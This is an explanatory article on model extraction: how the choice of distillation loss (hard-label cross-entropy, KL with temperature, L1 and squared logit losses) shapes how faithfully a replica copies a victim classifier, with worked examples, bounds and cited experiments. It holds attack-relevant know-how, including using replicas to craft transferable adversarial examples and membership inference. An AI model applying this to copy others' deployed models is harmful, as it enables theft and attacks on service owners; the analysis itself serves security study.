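# How the choice of distillation loss affects the fidelity of extracted models

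## Model extraction, distillation losses and fidelity

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can use the model but cannot see inside it. Many companies offer trained models as online services, where a customer sends an input, such as a photograph, and gets back the model's answer. An attacker can do this many thousands of times, then train a second model (the replica) on the answers to imitate the first (the victim). Training adjusts the replica's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to minimise a loss function. The loss function expresses the difference between the two models' answers as a single number. Different loss functions penalise different errors, so two replicas trained on the same answers may still classify inputs differently.

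Attackers took most of these losses from knowledge distillation, in which the owner of a large network, the teacher, trains a smaller one, the student, to imitate it. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name and its usual loss. Owners mostly want a student that performs its task well. An extracted model is also judged on its fidelity, which is how closely its answers match the victim's, mistakes included.

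### What a classifier returns

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats, foxes and owls. Each photograph that someone sends to it is a query. The network first computes one raw score per class, the logit. For a certain photograph of a cat, let the logits be 2 for cat, 1 for fox and −3 for owl. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities. With vᵢ for the victim's logit for class i,

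pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

which here gives 0.727 for cat, 0.268 for fox and 0.005 for owl. These three numbers together are the soft label. The name of the top class, "cat", is the hard label.

The original photograph's margin, the gap between its two highest logits, is 1. If someone alters the photograph little by little until the cat and fox logits are equal, it reaches the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the top class changes. A replica with exactly the victim's decision boundary, and the same class on each side, would return the victim's hard label for every possible photograph.

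The soft label contains hints about where that boundary runs. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) points out that high probabilities for several classes may mean that an image lies close to a boundary between them, which the hard label doesn't show. Small probabilities are informative too. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a classifier that sees a BMW gives tiny probabilities to both "garbage truck" and "carrot", but the truck's is far larger than the carrot's. A hard label among K classes carries at most log₂ K bits (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, *Extraction meets Distillation*), which is about 1.6 bits for the three animals and 10 bits for a thousand classes.

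In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels of output that a service might return: the hard label alone, the hard label with its probability, the probabilities of the top few classes, the full soft label, and the logits.

### How extraction differs from distillation

Distillation research commonly assumes that the student's trainer can inspect the teacher's internals and has its original training data, according to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate model extraction attacks. An attacker can use only methods in which the student learns from the outputs of a teacher that is already trained.

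Attackers usually lack the victim's training data, so they have to query the victim with surrogate data, which resemble the private data to varying degrees, or with inputs produced by a generator network. The logits are usually hidden too. Most classification services return probabilities, which users find easier to interpret, as Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) note in *Data-Free Model Extraction*. Language models treat each word or word fragment in a large vocabulary as a class, but their services commonly return probabilities for at most 20 of them, according to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026).

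The attacker also lacks the victim's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as its input or weights change. Training the replica does not require them, because the victim's answer is a fixed target and the attacker needs gradients only with respect to the replica's own weights. The victim's gradients become important when the attacker wants to adjust the queries so that the two models disagree as much as possible, because that calculation depends on how the victim's output changes with its input.

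When the true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a small term to the distillation loss that rewards the student for predicting them. They found that erring toward the correct answer helps a small student. In extraction, however, the same term would pull the replica away from the victim on inputs the victim gets wrong.

### The loss functions

Write p and q for the victim's and the replica's probabilities, and v and s for their logits. The least demanding loss is cross-entropy on hard labels. If the victim's top class is c, it is

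L(hard) = −log q꜀

The loss falls as the replica gives more probability to the victim's top class. Nothing else in the victim's answer affects it, so the attacker needs only the hard label.

The KL loss, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full soft labels:

L(KL) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Some attackers use cross-entropy on soft labels instead, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. For training this makes no difference. Since log(pᵢ / qᵢ) equals log pᵢ − log qᵢ,

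−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ = L(KL) − Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

and the last term, the entropy of the victim's answer, does not depend on the replica. For the cat photograph it adds 0.61 to the loss whatever the replica does. Adding a constant leaves the gradient as it was, so both losses change the replica's weights in the same way.

Trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one class, and then the small probabilities barely affect the KL loss. Hinton and colleagues describe a handwritten 2 with a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. The ratio shows which digit this 2 resembles, but both numbers are too close to zero to count. Their remedy is to divide the logits of both models by a temperature T before the softmax:

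pᵢ(T) = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

L(KL, T) = T² Σᵢ pᵢ(T) log(pᵢ(T) / qᵢ(T))

At T = 4, the soft label of the cat photograph flattens to 0.48, 0.38 and 0.14. The soft-label loss is multiplied by T² because its gradients shrink roughly as 1/T². Without this factor, changing the temperature would also change the weight of the soft labels relative to any hard-label term. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) still describes this factor as the convention. An attacker can change the temperature without seeing any logits by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one, which is how Jagielski and colleagues define their soft labels.

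Two other losses compare the logits directly. The L1 logit loss adds up the absolute differences and the squared logit loss adds up their squares:

L(L1) = Σᵢ |vᵢ − sᵢ|

L(sq) = Σᵢ (vᵢ − sᵢ)²

The L2 loss squares each logit error, so large errors dominate. Under the L1 loss, the gradient with respect to a replica's logit has the same magnitude whether that logit is off by 0.1 or by 3.

Both formulas need the victim's logits, but a full soft label works nearly as well. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a number that is the same for every class, so Truong and colleagues take the log-probabilities and subtract their mean. For the cat photograph, the log-probabilities are −0.32, −1.32 and −5.32. Their mean is −2.32, and subtracting it gives 2, 1 and −3. This recovers the logits exactly only if the true logits average zero. They very nearly did in the three victim architectures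 that Truong and colleagues checked, where the error of the recovered logits was about 0.00002 or less, compared with 4 to 5 for uncorrected log-probabilities. The method needs the probability of every class, so it fails if the service returns only the top few or rounds the small ones to zero.

Hinton and colleagues showed that at very high temperatures the KL loss becomes the squared logit loss, up to a constant factor, if each model's logits average zero. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, dropped that assumption and found an extra term. Adding 5 to all of a replica's logits changes none of its probabilities, so the KL loss stays the same at any temperature, whereas the squared logit loss rises. They also showed that as the temperature approaches zero, the rescaled gradient of the KL loss depends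 only on whether the two models have the same top class.

The losses can rank two imperfect replicas in opposite orders. Suppose the victim's logits for the cat photograph are 2, 1 and −3, replica A's are 1, 2 and −3, and replica B's are 1, 0 and −1. Replica B predicts "cat", as the victim does, but replica A predicts "fox".

| Loss | What the attacker needs | Replica A (fox) | Replica B (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
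| Cross-entropy on hard labels | Top class | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| KL, T = 1 | All probabilities | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KL, T = 4 | All probabilities | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| L1 logit | Logits, or all probabilities | 2 | 4 |
| Squared logit | Logits, or all probabilities | 2 | 6 |

The first two losses are lower for B, the replica that agrees with the victim. The other three are lower for A, because B's largest error is in the owl logit, which does not affect whether this picture is classified as a cat or a fox. One invented photograph cannot show which loss trains better replicas, since an error in the owl logit may matter a great deal for other pictures. If a replica matched the victim's logits perfectly, the last four losses would all be zero, so the choice among them matters only to the extent that the replica falls short, because it is too small or had too few queries or too little training time. Cross-entropy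 on hard labels would still be 0.32 for a perfect copy on this photograph, and the copy could reduce it by becoming more confident than the victim.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues sort extraction attacks by their goal. The easiest goal is accuracy, where the attacker wants the replica's top class to be the true one as often as possible on inputs from the victim's task. For fidelity, the attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a measure of similarity, and wants the replica's output to be similar to the victim's as often as possible. Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity by agreement, the share of inputs on which both models have the same top class. The limiting case is functional equivalence, where the two models return the same output for every possible input.

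Even a functionally equivalent model is not necessarily an identical copy, which queries can never guarantee. In many networks, doubling all of a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes no output, so different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

They illustrate the goals with a drawing of points from two classes and three lines that divide them. The solid blue line is the victim's boundary, which misclassifies some points. A functionally equivalent replica has exactly this boundary. The green line differs slightly from the blue one but leaves every point on the same side, so it agrees with the victim on all of them. The orange line classifies every point correctly and therefore disagrees with the victim wherever the victim errs. As the green line shows, two boundaries can agree on a whole test set and still differ, as long as no test point lies between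 them.

The same conflict shows up in a count. Let the animal classifier and two replicas, M and N, label ten photographs.

| Photograph | True class | Victim | Replica M | Replica N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | various | all correct | all correct | all correct |
| 7 | cat | fox | cat | fox |
| 8 | fox | cat | fox | cat |
| 9 | owl | owl | fox | owl |
| 10 | fox | fox | fox | cat |
| Accuracy | | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
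| Agreement with victim | | | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

M is the better classifier, better than the victim itself, and N is the better copy.

A replica's accuracy and its agreement with the victim can differ only on inputs the victim gets wrong, because on all other inputs the replica is correct exactly when it agrees with the victim. On any labelled test set, the two figures therefore differ by at most the victim's error rate, which is 20 percentage points here. Truong and colleagues attacked a victim with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, so the gap for replicas of that victim is at most 4.5 points. When a study of an accurate victim reports only the replica's accuracy, readers can still estimate agreement on ordinary test images. They can't use the accuracy figure to estimate agreement on unusual inputs or to tell whether the replica repeats the victim's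 particular mistakes.

Whether an attacker needs fidelity depends on their motive. *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) contrasts theft with reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for the service and has no use for the victim's errors, so they would choose the orange line, or replica M. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to learn about this particular victim to attack it in some other way, so they would choose N.

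After extracting a replica, attackers often use it to find adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a model change its answer. Because they have the replica's weights, they can compute such alterations for it and then try them on the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues call the share that also fool the victim transferability. An alteration that just crosses the replica's decision boundary will fool the victim only if the victim's boundary is in nearly the same place, so for this purpose agreement on slightly altered inputs is a better measure of fidelity than agreement on ordinary ones. Attackers can also use a replica for membership inference, which is working out whether a given record was in the victim's training data. This relies on the victim's confidence, which a count of matching top classes does not measure.

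In functionally equivalent extraction, the attacker solves for the target model's weights directly instead of training a copy to imitate its outputs. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear. The attacker finds the inputs at which a single unit switches on or off and calculates that unit's weights from the change in the output's slope there.

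So far this works on small networks. Jagielski and colleagues recovered networks with one hidden layer from high-precision logits. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of output to recover almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) showed that hard labels can suffice, though the effort required grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) extracted trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons from hard labels alone. The replicas agreed with the victims on over 98% of inputs, though these were random numbers, not images. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*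 (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to small image networks whose layout the attacker does not know.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, note that the efficient versions of these attacks typically depend on the victim model using 64-bit arithmetic, and do not apply to the larger 16-bit image networks they studied. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) recounts that researchers have used algebra to extract one part of production language models, the final layer that produces the scores.

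## Theory: what a low loss guarantees about decision boundaries

The KL loss and both logit losses are zero for a perfect copy, so the choice among them matters only when the replica is imperfect. The loss then affects where the remaining error ends up.

### How low the loss must be to preserve the top class

On a single input, a low enough loss rules out a change of class. Let c be the victim's top class, j any other class and m the victim's logit margin. The replica ranks c above j if s꜀ − sⱼ is positive, and this difference can be split up:

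s꜀ − sⱼ = (v꜀ − vⱼ) − (v꜀ − s꜀) − (sⱼ − vⱼ)

The first bracket is at least m. The other two are errors in single logits, and together they cannot exceed the L1 logit loss, which adds up the sizes of all such errors. So s꜀ − sⱼ is at least m − L(L1), and the replica keeps the victim's top class whenever

L(L1) < m

This threshold cannot be raised, because if the replica's top logit is too low by m/2 and its second logit is too high by m/2, the two classes tie at a loss of exactly m. The same pair of errors gives the smallest squared logit loss at which a tie can occur, 2(m/2)² = m²/2, so the condition for that loss is L(sq) < m²/2.

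For the KL loss the argument uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates the divergence to the absolute differences between probabilities:

L(KL) ≥ ½ (Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|)²

Let M be the victim's probability margin, p꜀ minus the second-highest probability. Before another class can draw level with c, the probability of c has to fall and that of the other class has to rise by at least M between them. The sum in the inequality is then at least M, and the loss at least M²/2. The top class is therefore safe if

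L(KL) < M²/2

Pinsker's inequality is nearly tight here. For the cat photograph, with probabilities 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005, it gives a threshold of 0.106. The lowest KL loss at which a replica can produce a tie is 0.110, which occurs when the replica assigns cat and fox 0.4975 each.

The condition for cross-entropy on hard labels is simpler and doesn't depend on the victim's margin. If −log q꜀ is below log 2 (about 0.69), then q꜀ is above one half, so no other class can have a higher probability.

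The table shows these conditions applied to the two imperfect replicas of the cat photograph from the previous section. Dividing logits by a temperature never changes their order, so the KL condition also holds at T = 4 if the threshold is multiplied by T² and M is the margin between the flattened probabilities.

| Loss | Class is safe below | Replica A (fox) | Replica B (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
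| Cross-entropy on hard labels | 0.69 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| KL, T = 1 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KL, T = 4 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| L1 logit | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Squared logit | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |

Replica B predicts the right class, but only the first two losses are low enough to prove it, because the others include its large error in the owl logit. The problem grows with the number of classes. If each of 100 logits is off by 0.1, the L1 logit loss is 10, which is more than almost any margin, but the gap between any two logits is off by at most 0.2.

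Attackers see an average loss over many inputs, so the guarantee has to be turned into one about averages. Pick any cut-off t. An input on which the two models disagree either has a probability margin of t or less, or has a KL loss of at least t²/2. The share of inputs with a loss that high cannot exceed the mean loss divided by t²/2. Hence

share of disagreements ≤ share of inputs with M ≤ t + 2 × (mean KL loss) / t²

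With a mean KL loss of 0.001 and t = 0.2, the last term is 5%. If 3% of inputs have margins below 0.2, the replica disagrees with the victim on at most 8% of inputs.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Soft-Label vs Hard-Label Training in Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of this for two classes, in which t is the smallest margin in the data. This removes the first term, but a single input with a small margin can make the bound useless. For example, if the smallest margin is 0.02, from an input with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, a mean loss of 0.001 gives an upper bound on disagreement of 500%.

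Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved another result about averages in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, which studies strong models that learn from the answers of weaker ones. The result holds for all f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence, its reverse (with p and q swapped) and the total absolute difference between probabilities. The student's average divergence from the truth differs from the teacher's by at most a multiple of the square root of the divergence between student and teacher. A replica with a low enough loss is therefore about as close to the truth on average as the victim, but it may err on different inputs.

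### Close to the boundary

At the decision boundary, the victim's margin is zero, so the loss threshold in the KL and logit guarantees is also zero. No positive loss is below that threshold, which makes the guarantees useless there. Just beside the boundary, these losses can even be lower for a replica that predicts the wrong class. For example, if the victim gives two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a replica that returns 0.49 and 0.51 has a lower loss than one that returns 0.9 and 0.1, although only the second predicts the victim's class.

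| Loss | Replica (0.49, 0.51), wrong class | Replica (0.9, 0.1), right class |
|---|---|---|
| KL, T = 1 | 0.0008 | 0.49 |
| L1 logit | 0.08 | 2.16 |
| Squared logit | 0.003 | 2.33 |
| Cross-entropy on hard labels | 0.71 | 0.11 |

The KL loss is about 600 times higher for the replica that matches the victim's class than for the one that doesn't. The logit losses are also higher for the matching replica, and only cross-entropy on hard labels is lower.

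Whether this is a fault depends on what the two replicas do on neighbouring inputs. In logits, the victim puts the first class ahead by 0.04, the first replica puts it behind by 0.04, and the second replica puts it ahead by 2.20. If each replica's error stays constant across neighbouring inputs, the first replica has moved the boundary slightly and disagrees with the victim only where the victim puts the first class ahead by less than 0.08. The second replica disagrees wherever the victim puts that class behind by less than 2.16. The second replica is therefore by far the worse copy and should have the higher KL loss.

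The second replica may instead be overconfident. If it multiplies every lead by 55, a lead of 0.04 still becomes 2.20, but the replica has exactly the same boundary as the victim and always predicts the same label. A single output is not enough to tell a shifted boundary from an exaggerated score. Soft-label losses penalise both, although only the shift reduces agreement.

The guarantees limit how far the replica's boundary can be from the victim's if the loss is low throughout a region, not merely on average. At any point on the replica's boundary, the victim's margin cannot exceed the L1 logit loss, because with a larger margin the replica would still choose the victim's class. If that loss is never above 0.2 and the victim's margin grows by 0.5 for each unit the input moves away from the victim's boundary, the replica's boundary lies within 0.4 units of the victim's. If the victim's scores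 change more slowly, the same loss allows a larger displacement. This displacement matters to an attacker who wants adversarial examples to transfer, but a low average loss on ordinary images does not limit it.

### Which errors each loss corrects

Training follows the gradient of the loss, so the gradients show which errors the replica corrects first. Under the KL loss at temperature T, the gradient with respect to the replica's logit for class k is

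T (qₖ(T) − pₖ(T))

The derivative of the loss with respect to the replica's logit sₖ is +1 or −1 for the L1 logit loss, depending on the direction of the error, and 2(sₖ − vₖ) for the squared logit loss, where vₖ is the victim's logit. On an input where the victim is confident, its logits might be (4, −4) and the replica's (3, −3). On an input near the boundary, the victim's logits might be (0.5, −0.5) and the replica's (−0.5, 0.5). Each logit is off by 1 in both cases, but the replica predicts the wrong class only on the second input.

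| Loss | Gradient size, confident input | Gradient size, input near the boundary | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on hard labels | 0.0025 | 0.73 | 296 |
| KL, T = 1 | 0.0021 | 0.46 | 216 |
| KL, T = 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 |
| L1 logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared logit | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The sizes are for the first logit, and the second has the same gradient with the opposite sign. An attacker can make up for a small overall gradient by taking larger training steps, but this doesn't change the ratio between the gradients from confident queries and from queries near the boundary. With KL at T = 1, it takes 216 confident queries to match the logit gradient of one query near the boundary, while with the logit losses both kinds of query give gradients of the same size.

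This concentration helps if the aim is to get the boundary right, because the confident input already has the correct class. It is a drawback if few queries land near a boundary, since most of the attacker's queries then teach the replica very little. (Small gradients are also the usual argument against KL for training the generator in data-free extraction, but there the gradients are with respect to the query.)

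The pattern follows from an approximation. Write dᵢ = sᵢ − vᵢ for the error in each logit. Substituting the softmax formula into the KL loss at T = 1 gives

L(KL) = log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ + dⱼ) − log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ) − Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ

For small errors, the first logarithm can be expanded around the victim's logits. Its first-order term is Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ, which cancels the last term of the formula. The second-order term is left:

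L(KL) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)², with d̄ = Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ

This is half the variance of the logit errors, with each class weighted by the victim's probability. So the KL loss is roughly a squared logit loss in which unlikely classes hardly count. In the cat photograph, raising only the fox logit by 0.5 gives a KL loss of 0.026, but raising only the owl logit by 0.5 gives 0.0007. In both cases, the L1 logit loss is 0.5 and the squared logit loss is 0.25.

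With two classes, the approximation becomes ½ p₁p₂(d₁ − d₂)². The product p₁p₂ is 0.25 on the boundary and 0.0003 for the confident victim with logits (4, −4), about 750 times smaller. The ratio in the table is lower because errors of 1 are too large for the approximation to be accurate. Near the boundary in this two-class case, the KL loss is close to a quarter of the squared logit loss if both models' logits are shifted to average zero. The two losses therefore push the extracted model in the same direction there, but give different weight to errors elsewhere.

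Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved what each loss implies about the other. For logits that average zero, the mean squared logit loss is always at least twice the mean KL loss. Matching the logits closely therefore also matches the probabilities. The reverse holds only if neither model ever gives any class a probability below some floor τ, which must be under one third:

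mean squared logit loss ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × mean KL loss

With a floor of 0.001, the factor is about 190,000, so a KL loss of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared logit loss is below 191. Nielsen and colleagues also showed that the dependence on 1/τ cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic factors.

The KL loss barely penalizes logit errors on classes with very low probability. If the victim gives owl a probability of one in a million on a photograph and the replica gives it one in a billion, with the other logits equal, the KL loss is 0.000006 and the squared logit loss is about 48. The error doesn't change the predicted class for that photograph. But the replica uses the same weights to compute owl scores for other pictures, so the error may shift the boundary between owls and foxes. The KL loss would correct this only if some queries were close enough to that boundary for owl to have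 a substantial probability.

The two logit losses are more closely related to each other. Under the same floor, the mean squared logit loss is at most 2|log τ| times the mean L1 logit loss, a factor of about 14 when τ is 0.001. The floor limits the size of each error, so the square of an error is at most that limit times the error. The two losses differ mainly on small errors. The L1 gradient doesn't shrink as the error does, so training keeps correcting at full strength the slight errors that decide the class near a boundary. With a fixed step size, L1 training also overshoots, so the attacker has to reduce the step size towards the end.

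### What temperature changes

The approximation extends to any temperature with a single change. The errors become dᵢ/T, the factor T² cancels the division, and the weights become the flattened probabilities:

L(KL, T) ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ(T) (dᵢ − d̄)², with d̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ(T) dᵢ

Raising the temperature shifts weight from the victim's high-probability classes to its low-probability ones. For the cat photograph at T = 4, an error in the fox logit raises the loss only about twice as much as the same error in the owl logit, compared with 40 times as much at T = 1.

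Kim and colleagues derived both extremes from the gradient, without assuming small errors. As the temperature rises without limit, the gradient for K classes tends to

(1/K)(sₖ − vₖ) − (1/K²) Σⱼ (sⱼ − vⱼ)

The first part is the gradient of a squared logit loss, and the second is the extra term they found, which subtracts the average error. In the two-class comparison above, both inputs would have a gradient of size 0.5.

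Kim and colleagues think the second part hinders logit matching, and they observed that their students' average logit drifted away from zero at high temperatures. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, argued instead that the average logit keeps its initial value because the KL gradients over all classes sum to zero. If both models start with the same average logit, high-temperature KL and logit matching would then be equivalent.

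The gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent keeps the sum over classes of the final layer's weights fixed. Unless these sums start at exactly zero, the average logit can still drift, because training changes the activations that the weights multiply. This drift does not affect fidelity as measured by agreement, because adding the same amount to every logit moves no decision boundary.

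At the other extreme, as the temperature approaches zero, softmax gives all the probability to the top class. The gradient divided by T then tends to

1[k is the replica's top class] − 1[k is the victim's top class]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. When the two models agree, nothing happens. When they disagree, training raises the replica's logit for the victim's class and lowers the one for its own. Kim and colleagues call this label matching. They suggest a factor of T in place of T² at temperatures below 1, since otherwise the gradient itself fades to nothing.

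Zero loss under label matching does not guarantee that the replica agrees with the victim, even though the method seems ideal for maximising agreement. The loss, once divided by T, is the replica's highest logit minus its logit for the victim's top class, which is the perceptron loss. A replica that gives every class the same score on every input therefore has zero loss but no decision boundary.

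So a low temperature concentrates training on the inputs where the class is in doubt, and a high one spreads it over all the logits. We cannot tell from the derivation which is better for fidelity. When Kim and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-100, test accuracy mostly rose with temperature, but they did not report how often the students agreed with the teacher.

### When hard labels recover the boundary

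Agreement makes a poor training loss because it is a count, so a tiny change in the replica's weights usually leaves it unchanged and the gradient is zero. Cross-entropy on hard labels is a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the count. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when minimising a surrogate also minimises the number of errors.

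They considered two classes and losses φ(α), where α is the model's score for the correct label, positive if the model is right and negative if it is wrong. Cross-entropy has this form, with φ(α) = log(1 + exp(−α)) and α equal to the gap between the two logits. They required φ to be classification-calibrated. This means that when an input can come with either label and one label is more frequent, the lowest expected loss a model can reach while preferring the rarer label is higher than the lowest it can reach overall. A convex φ is calibrated exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Cross-entropy meets this condition, with a slope of −½. The perceptron loss does not, because it has a kink at zero.

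For every calibrated loss there is an increasing function ψ, equal to zero at zero, such that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess loss

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any model could achieve. If the excess loss goes to zero, so does the excess error rate. In extraction the "correct" label is the victim's answer, so the error rate is the rate of disagreement.

For cross-entropy, ψ(θ) is close to θ²/2 when θ is small, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows up to 14% excess disagreement. This bound is weak because it covers labels that are almost a coin toss. Bartlett and colleagues proved tighter bounds for cases where such labels are rare. The extreme case is a victim that always gives the same answer to the same input. By the log 2 condition, the loss is then at least 0.69 on every input where the extracted model disagrees with the victim, so the disagreement rate is at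 most the mean loss divided by 0.69. A mean loss of 0.01 therefore allows at most 1.4% disagreement. This argument works for any number of classes and needs no assumption about the victim's margins.

If the service instead samples its label from the victim's probabilities, as language models often do with words, the expected cross-entropy on those labels equals the cross-entropy on the soft label. With enough answers, the attacker would be minimising the KL loss without seeing the probabilities.

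In their theorem, Bartlett and colleagues let the model be any function and measure the loss over the whole population of inputs, which removes the errors from a limited network and a limited sample. An attacker comes close to these conditions only with a large replica, many queries and successful training. Even then, the theorem covers only the distribution of inputs from which the attacker draws queries. If no queries fall near part of the victim's boundary, the replica's boundary there can be far off even when the loss is close to zero.

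### Too little capacity or too few queries

When the ideal conditions fail, minimising different losses can produce different boundaries. For example, a replica might be so limited that it must give the same answer for three pictures. The victim gives cat a probability of 0.6 for the first two pictures and 0.1 for the third, with the remaining probability on fox. The victim's hard labels are therefore cat, cat and fox, so the most faithful single answer is cat.

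| Loss | What the best single answer matches | Probability of cat | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, T = 1 | Average probability | 0.43 | 1 of 3 |
| Squared logit | Average logit gap | 0.39 | 1 of 3 |
| L1 logit | Median logit gap | 0.60 | 2 of 3 |
| Cross-entropy on hard labels | Share of hard labels | 0.67 | 2 of 3 |

The victim is much more confident about the fox than about either cat, so under the KL and squared logit losses the fox prediction outweighs the two cat predictions. The L1 logit loss is minimized by the median of the victim's logits, which doesn't depend on how extreme the third picture's logit is. With two classes, the median always gives the majority label, so here L1 is as good for fidelity as hard labels. With more classes, the median is taken separately for each logit, and the class with the highest median may not be the majority class.

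Soft labels have an advantage when queries are limited. Suppose the attacker can morph a cat into a fox with a slider, and the victim's cat logit exceeds its fox logit by 5 at position 1 and by 3 at position 2. If the gap changes linearly with position and the replica has the same form, these two answers place the boundary at position 3.5, where the gap is zero. The hard label is "cat" at both positions, which shows only that the boundary is beyond 2. If the slider ends at 10 and the label there is "fox", an attacker with only hard labels needs about ten more queries, halving the interval each time, to locate the boundary to within 0.01.

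In the slider example, the KL loss and both logit losses can all reach zero, and they all put the boundary in the same place. The advantage therefore comes from the soft label, whichever of these losses is used. It also depends on the replica having the right form. If the victim's gap bends between positions 2 and 3.5, the extrapolation is wrong.

### A bound for very wide networks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, derived a bound on the fidelity gap, the probability that replica and victim disagree on a new input. They used the neural tangent kernel, a theory in which an extremely wide network barely moves from its initial weights during training. Its output then depends almost linearly on the change in its weights, and a matrix Θ records how similar any two training inputs look to the network. For N queries and K classes, their bound has three parts:

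fidelity gap ≤ (share of queries on which the replica's lead for the victim's class is at most γ) + (4K·C / (γN)) √Tr(Θ) + 3 √(log(2M₀/δ) / (2N))

γ is a margin the analyst chooses, Tr(Θ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Θ, and M₀ is a whole number that depends on γ and N. C measures the complexity of the change that training made to the victim's outputs. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Increasing γ shrinks the second term but raises the first, because more queries count as too close to the boundary. With 50,000 queries and 95% confidence, the last term alone is at least 0.018.

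The assumptions favor the attacker. The replica has the victim's architecture and initial weights. The attacker has no query limit, queries all of the victim's training inputs and sees all the probabilities. The proof also assumes that the replica reaches zero loss on these queries.

The proof also appears to contain a mistake. It shows that C is the square of a certain norm but then uses C in place of the norm, so the second part should contain √C. When C is below 1, the printed bound is too low. Zhang and colleagues' estimates of C for their CIFAR-10 victims are all far below 1 (the highest is 0.015), although they computed these from at most 400 images and used probabilities instead of logits.

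The bound can't be used to rank losses, because it doesn't specify the loss function and assumes that training has brought the loss to zero. The formula for the replica's final weights doesn't contain the loss either. It takes the change that training made to the victim's weights and keeps only the part that the queries can reveal. In this idealised setting, fidelity depends on the queries and the victim.

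Zhang and colleagues found, however, that in networks of normal width Θ changed during training and often lacked a mathematical property the theory requires. They also ran the attack on 16 CIFAR-10 victims, using cross-entropy, each victim's own architecture and all its training images. The replicas agreed with their victims on 72% to 90% of test images.

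## Controlled distillation experiments: how closely students copy teachers

A low loss guarantees agreement, but training may not reach one. An attacker rarely knows whether the queries, the architecture or the training caused a replica to disagree with its victim. Distillation researchers control the teacher, so they can rule out these causes one at a time.

### Why identical networks still disagree

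In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) gave students the same architecture as their teachers. They trained the students on soft labels alone, using cross-entropy scaled by the usual T² factor. This loss has the same gradient as the KL loss.

On an easy task this worked almost perfectly. The teacher, a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, classified about 85% of test digits correctly. The student learned from the teacher's answers on the 60,000 standard training digits and up to about 700,000 further handwritten characters. It agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits, so it must have reproduced nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

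On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the student copied its teacher much less closely. The teacher, a standard 20-layer image network called ResNet-20, classified 70.5% of test images correctly. A student with the same architecture agreed with it on about 77% of test images. Starting the student from the same random weights as the teacher made no difference (77.1% against 77.2%).

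Lack of capacity cannot explain this, since the student would have matched the teacher perfectly if it had learned the same weights. In experiments with larger teachers, doubling the student's depth added only two or three points of agreement.

Stanton and colleagues next tested how the student's training images affected agreement. Adding synthetic photographs from a generator network raised a 56-layer student's test agreement, but it stayed below 80%. With an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, shifted and mirrored training images gave 84.5% agreement at T = 4. Blending pairs of images gave 86%, the best result of any method they tried. Mixing in random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers lowered agreement, so attackers who use whatever images they have may get less faithful copies.

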